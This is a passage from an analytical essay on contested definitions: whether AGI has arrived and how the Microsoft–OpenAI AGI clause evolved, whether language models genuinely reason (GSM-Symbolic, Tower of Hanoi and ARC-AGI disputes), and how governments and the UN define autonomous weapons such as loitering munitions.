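| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Not met | AGI needs 100 percent, and Astra's lost learning, as Forrester describes it, points to a low memory score |

Those who think AGI has arrived have a respectable argument that doesn't depend on Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made it in 2023, comparing that year's chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but historians call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for almost any calculation. A system can likewise be general and still be bad at many things. On this view, the important change came when one model could attempt nearly any task put to it in words, and later models have improved on that ability.

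Forrester also deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, in August 2025. They call for software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester judges that Astra now meets the first of four stages, clearly on tools, only just on learning, and least convincingly on collaboration. But it describes stage one as acting effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which seems too narrow to call general.

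Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the best-known claim three days after the launch, announcing that "AGI has arrived" without giving any criteria. It was his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*), and OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

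Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write the Hendrycks definition and then pointed to ten harder requirements from a bet. The charge seems weak, because the bet is older than the definition if it is the one he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. Astra also probably fails the definition Marcus helped write, so he doesn't need the harder list to make his case.

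Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right. Walsh treats one missing human ability as enough to rule out AGI, whereas Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask whether the system has a very wide range of abilities. The history of the term supports both views. Researchers adopted it to distinguish broad systems from chess machines, and Astra is plainly broad in that sense. They also used it for the goal of a machine that could do everything people can.

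Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. Half of the entries in the table support her view. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, because different abilities can interfere with each other. Young children, for instance, learn flexibly but plan badly.

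### Executives who stopped needing the word

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described AGI in several ways that are hard to reconcile. At the end of 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasts this with the company's earlier talk of elevating humanity. In September 2025 Altman raised a much higher standard, which no human has met, when he asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that worked out quantum gravity and explained how it did so would count as AGI. Deutsch said it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Windows Central reports that Altman has also suggested AGI may already have "whooshed by".

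Sam Altman told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". In 2026 he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but said it was "sort of" here.

Other executives had backed away earlier from AGI as a term or a milestone. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that he found "AGI" imprecise and loaded with science fiction, and preferred "powerful AI". Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in early 2025 that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would look instead for economic growth of about 10 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still uses the term. He said in early 2026, as Todd reports, that AGI "could arrive in 5 years".

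Altman is right that AGI is "very poorly defined", and it is sensible to drop a term that nobody can define. Walsh accepts the description but thinks the word still matters to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nadella also had an interest when he dismissed self-declared milestones, because Microsoft stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI declared one.

### The clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to help it build AGI, and received rights to use its technology. The nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI had a mission to make AGI benefit everyone, and did not want an investor to own it. The licence therefore covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI said on its website that its own board would decide when it had reached AGI.

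This let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI, though it stood to gain from saying so. Microsoft had little protection beyond the Charter's wording, and almost every term in it is open to dispute. At the end of 2024, *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. That was reportedly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive.

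Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. As a measure of intelligence the figure fails in the same way as chess did, because something that isn't generally intelligent could reach it. It can fail in the other direction too, since a brilliant model with five equally brilliant competitors might earn very little. But the clause also had a commercial purpose, which was to settle when Microsoft had received enough, and for that a profit figure makes sense. (OpenAI has reported no profit anywhere near it, although "could generate" leaves some room.)

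On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. According to the companies' announcement, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would still end once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. *Scientific American* asked how the experts would decide. The agreement had improved on the choice of judge, but the announcement named no panel members and gave them no test for AGI, so the criterion was as open as before.

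Six months later, the question stopped mattering to the contract. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, the company pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is unchanged, but total payments are now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention AGI, but The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone. These terms still appear to be in force as of December 2026.

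| Version | Who or what decides | What AGI changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence does not cover it |
| 2023, as reported | Capacity to earn about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Revenue share and access to research methods end |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The reported profit test and the panel changed how the parties would recognise AGI. The April amendment left every definition alone but removed the consequences that depended on them. Fixed dates were probably the better bargain for two companies that could not agree on what AGI meant, and both gave something up to get them. The public was not represented in the negotiation, although the clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of an investor's hands for everyone's benefit.

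Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" a little over four months after the amendment. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes these remarks from The New Stack, and Android Authority also reports the point about the contract. There is no evidence that OpenAI gave up the clause so that it could say this, and Altman's talk of having "basically" built AGI shows that its executives could use the word loosely anyway. But under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the panel's decision. In September, Brockman could make the claim at a product launch without that review and let customers judge it.

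## Reasoning as a result and reasoning as a process

Most definitions of general intelligence include the ability to reason, and people use the word "reason" in two senses. In the first, a system reasons if it reliably reaches correct conclusions that take several steps, each depending on the one before. In the second, it must also get there by the right kind of process. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the second sense, defining logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The goal must be novel so that memorised solutions and the imitation of familiar steps don't count.

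Anyone can check a system's result, but checking the process that produced it requires looking inside the system or inferring the process from its mistakes. Researchers have mostly relied on the mistakes.

### Both definitions are old

In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A few years later the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved more than 200 of the book's theorems in under three minutes of computing. Wang's program got far better results, but Newell and Simon wanted a machine that solved problems as people do, by working backwards from the theorem and using rules of thumb. Wang used a systematic method that settles any statement of this kind.

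Philosophers later made the demand for the right process explicit. In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules, without understanding the questions or his answers. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. He argued that it would have no intelligence, however well it talked, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. The process definition used by critics of language models therefore existed before the models' scores rose.

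People did change how they interpreted the scores. In 2021 OpenAI researchers published GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to diagnose why language models struggled with multi-step mathematical reasoning. A low score meant that a model reasoned badly. By 2024 the best models scored above 90 percent, and Mirzadeh and colleagues asked whether such scores showed reasoning at all. These two interpretations can be consistent if solving the problems is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient to show it. That argument would have been more convincing if someone had said in 2021 that high scores would not count as evidence of reasoning.

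### From a prompt to a product

In 2022 Google researchers found that a large language model solved more problems when its prompt included examples with the steps written out. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM model from 18 to 57 percent. The paper's title says the method "elicits reasoning", but the researchers left open whether the network was actually reasoning.

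OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and "reasoning model" soon became a product category. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The label makes the criterion for reasoning easier to meet, because a model now qualifies by how it was trained and doesn't have to pass any test.

Calling a system a "reasoning model" doesn't establish that it reasons, whether reasoning is defined as a result or as a process. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On one set of mathematics problems, the ordinary versions did about as well when they could generate the same total amount of text over repeated attempts. On harder and newer problems, the reasoning models did better. Other researchers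 have found that a model's written steps don't always match its final answer, so the steps are also an unreliable guide to the process.

### GSM-Symbolic and the smaller kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the model's range on the new tests, which suggests that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o's score hardly dropped on the new versions.

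The spread is weaker evidence than it looks. If a pupil slipped at random on a fifth of all questions, their scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18. So gaps of 12 or 15 points show that the models made mistakes, but not that new names and numbers caused them.

In a second experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such questions fell by over 65 percent for Phi-3-mini, and significantly even for o1-preview. Showing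 the models eight worked versions of the same question, without the added remark, helped only some of them. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning formally.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles because they could raise the difficulty in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involve jumping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. The main experiments used 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of output.

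The models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt did not prevent it. Near this point, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the models lacked generalisable reasoning.

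In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment's design caused much of the failure. In the river puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs, but the study had scored models as failing these cases. Lawsen also blamed output limits, since a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks needs about 328,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

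Lawsen was right that some of the boat puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them. But output limits don't explain the collapse. A twelve-disk solution fits within 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks. He suggests that they stopped early to save space. That would explain an incomplete list of moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first error came around move 40 of 255.

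Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking for only the next few moves. It still did much worse from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse than one, often getting stuck in loops. On solvable river puzzles, however, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which most of the models in the original study had already failed. Shojaee and colleagues had cited that early failure in defending their result, so their defence seems to hold for some models but not the whole class.

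A collapse in accuracy need not mean that a model suddenly stops reasoning, because a small error rate on each move produces the same general pattern. If a model has an independent 99 percent chance of getting each move right, it will finish five disks in 73 percent of attempts, eight disks in 8 percent and ten disks in 0.003 percent. This calculation is too simple to explain all the results, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness from its output, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

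If small errors are the trouble, correcting each one should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each model call a single move to work out, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

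With *p* at 99 percent and *k* at 4, the vote is wrong about once in 96 million moves. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error, and small non-reasoning models were enough. The whole system reasons about this puzzle under the result definition, but it is less clear whether it does under the process definition, because engineers had divided the task into steps. The researchers leave that question to philosophers.

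Shojaee and colleagues also rejected Lawsen's use of programs. They compared it to letting software do the integration in a mathematics exam, and they appealed to the Chinese room. Four of the six had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, which also invoked the Chinese room, so this was not a new standard for them. They pointed out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct one may come from memory. That is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, but their own test has the opposite problem, because listing a thousand moves once the rule is known mostly measures care.

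### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, and each version of his ARC-AGI puzzles tries to block a way of scoring well without it. In the first version, the solver sees a few coloured grids that follow an unstated rule and must produce the next one. The hidden puzzles were new, so memorised answers didn't help. Programs could still solve some of them by trying enormous numbers of candidate rules, so the second version left out puzzles that could be solved this way. The third version uses small games without instructions because, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), even carefully made fixed puzzles lose their value once developers train on data aimed at them.

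Claims based on these scores have quickly become outdated. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reported that language models still scored below 20 percent on the second version, and took this to show that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are separate. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that on December 4 the ARC Prize Foundation announced a winning score of 91.25 percent in its annual contest, up from 24.03 percent the year before. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry that reached 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard with an open model, limited hardware and no internet access.

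Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9 percent and cost less to run. Faisal reports 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with the same kind of software. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent by changing the agent software.

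The higher figures seem fairer for tasks that depend on memory, since a person who forgot their thinking after every move would also play badly. But a 37-point difference could decide whether a model passes, so letting developers choose the software could let them choose the result. ARC Prize rightly publishes both numbers.

ARC Prize also has some evidence about process. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and it wrote down the games' rules in a symbolic shorthand of its own. This behavior is hard to describe as recall. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network, and a person can read every step of its reasoning. It scored only 13.33 percent on the second version's public puzzles, but anyone who requires explicit, readable logic has to rank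 it above every system that scored higher.

### New proofs as evidence

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Nobody has an explanation that a person could read. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It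 Will Change Everything*, 2026).

By the result definition, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as clear a case of reasoning as there could be. It also fits the 2024 process definition well, because its steps are logical and there was no existing proof to memorise. It is less clear who did the reasoning. Alpöge guided the search for months, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Some less famous results are better evidence of a machine reasoning without help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

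A valid proof doesn't show how a machine found it, as a sceptic can point out, but the same is true of human proofs. Mathematicians reach proofs through hunches, analogies and false starts, then tidy them up. If logical steps count as reasoning only when they also guided the discovery, much of human mathematics isn't reasoning either.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against "genuine reasoning" usually has this form:

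1. A system reasons only if it reaches conclusions by logical steps that don't depend on the wording or length of the problem.
2. Irrelevant details and extra length don't throw off a system that works this way.
3. They do throw off language models.
4. So language models don't reason.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The table shows how each premise applies to four cases, with the third premise read as a claim about the case in question.

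| Case | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator | Meets the condition, though few people would say it reasons | True until the display is full | False |
| A student reciting a memorised proof | Explains why reciting isn't reasoning | No test, since the student works nothing out | True, as a small change to the theorem defeats the student |
| A person who slips on a ten-disk tower | Meets the condition only if it allows for slips | False | True |
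| A new machine-checked proof | The written steps qualify; the search is unknown | No test | False of the proof, unknown for the system behind it |

The memorised proof seems to be the best support for the first premise, but it doesn't count as reasoning under the result definition either, because that definition requires reliability and the student can't prove anything else. The two definitions give different answers only for something like Block's machine, which looks up every answer and never fails, and nobody could build it. So the first premise may well be right, but it rarely matters in practice. The calculator example also shows that following rules exactly is not enough. People seem to want a reasoner to choose the steps as well.

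The second premise is the weak one. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, and most people would make a mistake if they had to solve it in their heads. *LEAD* (2026) distinguishes choosing the wrong move in such puzzles from losing track of where the pieces are. Someone who knows the rule but misplaces a disk has made only the second kind of error. An argument's content also misleads people. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments 71 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10 percent of the time when it wasn't. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild who understood mathematics wouldn't vary as their models did, but they didn't test any schoolchildren.

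A critic can weaken the premise to say that reasoning makes such failures rarer. The conclusion then becomes a matter of degree, which the result definition already allows.

The third premise is about particular models, and the experiments behind it used models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a reason not to assume the same results for later models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but scored poorly on two-dimensional puzzle games. Much of that weakness went away when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

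### Which failures still count

Some findings about brittleness matter whether reasoning is defined as a result or as a process. An answer of 185 kiwis is wrong however the model arrived at it, and real questions contain remarks like the one about small fruit. The trouble with long sequences also matters, because it persisted when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the output limit. However, it applies to a model working alone, and voting on each step can largely fix it where each step has a checkable answer. The most awkward result for defenders of the 2025 models is that supplying an algorithm did not help the models, since following given steps is about the simplest logical process there is.

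The impossible river crossings drop out altogether, and the spread of scores on *GSM-Symbolic* nearly does.

The remaining failures still matter despite the Riemann proof. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can make many bad suggestions and still reach a correct proof. A user who asks the same model about kiwis usually has no such checker.

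## Autonomy in weapons and the case of loitering munitions

Autonomous weapons were in use before governments defined them, whereas people defined intelligence and reasoning long before any machine came close to either. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that it can search for targets, track them, judge whether they are threats and fire without an operator's help. The Pentagon first published a definition of an autonomous weapon in 2012. Governments have therefore written their definitions knowing which of their own weapons each wording would cover.

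Loitering munitions are the hardest weapons to classify as autonomous or not. Two nearly identical aircraft can be classified differently, and sometimes one aircraft's classification depends on its settings.

### From launch to impact

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, waits over an area and then dives into a target. An attack has roughly six stages:

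1. People choose the search area and describe the target. The description, called a target profile, might be a list of radar signals or a model trained on pictures of tanks.
2. A crew launches the munition, which flies to the area and circles.
3. Its sensors search for objects.
4. An operator or the software identifies an object by comparing it with the profile.
5. An operator or the software selects it, which means deciding to attack this object and not another one, or none.
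6. The munition dives, steering itself towards the target.

People always carry out the first stage, and the last few seconds are usually automatic. The types differ mainly in whether a person or the weapon carries out the fourth and fifth stages, and in whether anyone can call off the dive.

Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, destroys air-defence radars. Once it reaches its area, it detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), it can search for more than two and a half hours, so the crew can launch it without knowing whether there is a radar in the area. An ordinary anti-radiation missile, such as the American HARM, also homes on radar emissions, but a pilot normally fires it at a radar that someone has already found. The two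 seekers do much the same job, but more of the Harpy's target selection happens after launch.

Most later types have a camera and a two-way radio link. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), manufacturers say that the operator watches the video, authorises a strike on a target the system has marked, and can call off the attack if, say, a bus drives into view. Operators of early versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 gave up control only for the final dive, except that the munition could keep chasing a chosen target if it lost the link.

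That human approval may be a matter of policy more than engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, but an army could probably drop this step without needing a new aircraft.

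### Five definitions

In November 2012, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). It defined a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* calls this the most common definition. The January 2023 version replaced "a human operator" with "an operator". Sari points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the edit doesn't change the meaning. The Pentagon's announcement said that "the core of the directive remains unchanged" (reprinted in ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

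The directive also has a semi-autonomous class, for weapons "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The label matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review by senior officials. Autonomous weapons need that review before the military develops or fields them, unless they qualify for an exemption.

The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon *can* do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users *intend*. A drone like the Altius, which may be able to attack alone but normally waits for approval, arguably meets both. The phrase "specific target group" is also ambiguous. The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones after a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes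 earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it isn't clear that a person selected those targets. This is a good example of open texture, because the wording was adequate until someone could build such a swarm.

An updated US directive may replace these definitions. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the update within 90 days, and annual reviews after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as part of a wider push to adopt AI faster. A week later, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any rewrite that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The deadline was September 3, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it.

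Britain's definition required much more. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of deciding for itself how to achieve what its commander wanted, which would in effect make it "self-aware". The ministry kept the part about intent in its 2017 doctrine. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee called this definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The same month, according to Sari, British diplomats told the United Nations that Phalanx could detect targets but could not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. In 2024 the government rejected another Lords committee's request to adopt a working definition.

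The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has one of the widest definitions of an autonomous weapon. In 2015 it counted searching for, detecting or tracking a target as selecting it. Its 2026 wording covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". The ICRC regards even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

In April 2018, China proposed five criteria for lethal autonomous weapons at the UN talks. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control "during the entire process of executing a task", be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by itself in ways "exceeding human expectations". In 2022, China used a very similar list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a separate class of acceptable ones.

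The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Such a system consists of at least one weapon and other technological parts "operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

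EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, suggests that the words "operating together" may change the substance of the definition. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station whose data a missile battery can use but does not need in order to fire. The chair of the talks maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network the sensor that spots a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, and all of them could now count as parts of a weapon. States might then have to give each of them the same legal review as a new missile.

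### Libya and Ukraine

Two loitering munitions come up constantly as proof that autonomous weapons have already fought. The evidence for both is thinner than their reputation suggests.

The Kargu-2 is a small multi-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that a year earlier, forces of the Tripoli government had used drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, against retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel wrote that these systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a true "fire, forget and find" capability. It described what the programming allowed but did not identify a strike in which the drone chose its own target, or anyone who died in one. Newspapers nevertheless reported this as the first killing by an autonomous robot.

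STM disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says a human operator performs its precision strikes. Sari adds that even if the panel was right, its account doesn't show that the drone did everything a targeting staff does, such as building a file on a target and checking it. That is true, but no definition except perhaps the British one requires that much. A drone that matched a truck to a stored profile and dived on it would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

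The V2U is a Russian loitering munition. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. It keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. The claim is more specific than the one about Libya, and Ukraine is well placed to examine the wreckage. But the claim comes from one side in a war, and wreckage can't show whether an operator approved the last target. An inspector may find a camera and a processor that can recognise vehicles, but the same aircraft could attack with or without an operator's approval.

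The V2U can probably attack unaided, and the Kargu-2 may be able to. Nobody outside the armies that use them knows how often either has done so. Even the Harpy's record is uncertain. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has used such systems in their autonomous mode.

### Six weapons under the five definitions

The table applies each definition as worded. "Disputed" means that the answer depends on whether the Kargu-2 can attack without an operator.

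| Weapon | US, 2023 | UK, 2011 | ICRC | China, 2018 | UN experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operator-approved munition | Semi-autonomous | No | No | No | Unclear if it *could* attack without approval |
| Kargu-2 | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| V2U | Autonomous, if Ukraine is right | No | Yes, if Ukraine is right | No | Yes, if Ukraine is right |
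| Phalanx | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No | Yes, a rudimentary one | No | Probably not |

No weapon qualifies in the British or Chinese columns. The landmine comes closest to China's criteria. It is lethal, it acts with no human control, most types can't be called back once armed, and it is indiscriminate, killing whoever steps on it. It fails only because it doesn't learn. The V2U may do better on learning, but it looks for particular targets, so it is hardly indiscriminate in the sense China described.

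Landmines fail the UN test for a different reason. A mine reacts to pressure or proximity without making any comparison, so it is hard to say that it identifies or selects a target. Delegations also think another part of the treaty covers mines well enough. Whether Phalanx meets the test is less certain, because it mostly shoots at missiles, and destroying a missile doesn't kill anyone. But the UN wording depends on what a system can do, and Phalanx can also hit crewed aircraft.

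### Does anything in service count?

Critics of the talks often suspect that states define autonomy to exclude their existing weapons. Britain's definition at least had that effect. Ministers assured Parliament that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. But under their definition, nobody had such weapons or knew how to build one, so Parliament learned very little from the assurance about what the armed forces might buy.

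It fits China too. Few generals would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that attacked everything, so China could support a ban on using such weapons while giving up almost nothing. A kinder interpretation is that military powers would sign only a narrow ban on the worst weapons, and both interpretations may be true.

But the suspicion is wrong about the United States. The 2012 definition plainly covered Phalanx, a gun the Navy had operated for more than three decades. The Pentagon kept such weapons in the category but exempted them from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a ship or base against sudden attack. Outsiders can at least see what the exemption covers and argue about it.

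The UN talks are the best place to look for motive, because the chairs recorded what delegations wanted. Sari traces the wording through these versions:

| Date | What a system had to do without human intervention |
|---|---|
| 2019 | "Identification, selection or engagement", so any one would do |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, "or support the accomplishment of these tasks" |
| November 2024 | "Identify and/or select, and engage" |
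| May 2025 | "Select and engage", with identifying treated as part of selecting |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage, unless the attackers had already determined the specific target or group |
| September 2026 | Be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging |

The dispute is over whether the definition should join its three functions with "or" or "and". With "or", a missile that only steers itself could count. With "and", a system falls outside the definition as soon as a person performs one of the functions. In early 2025 some delegations said they preferred "and" because they did not want to risk "prohibiting/regulating weapons systems that are already used in accordance with IHL", meaning the laws of war. They also cited the group's 2019 report as authority for "and", although the report uses "or". At the first session of 2026,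 delegations again worried that the draft might cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully.

Some states said they wanted to keep weapons already in service out of the definition, and they partly succeeded. The June draft left out a missile fired at a radar that the crew had already picked, but the September text still covers the Harpy on any natural reading and may cover a good deal more. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, also kept open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so those states could still ask for exemptions.

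The wording became narrower between 2019 and December 2025, at least judging by the number of functions, but the word "capable" may have widened it again in September.

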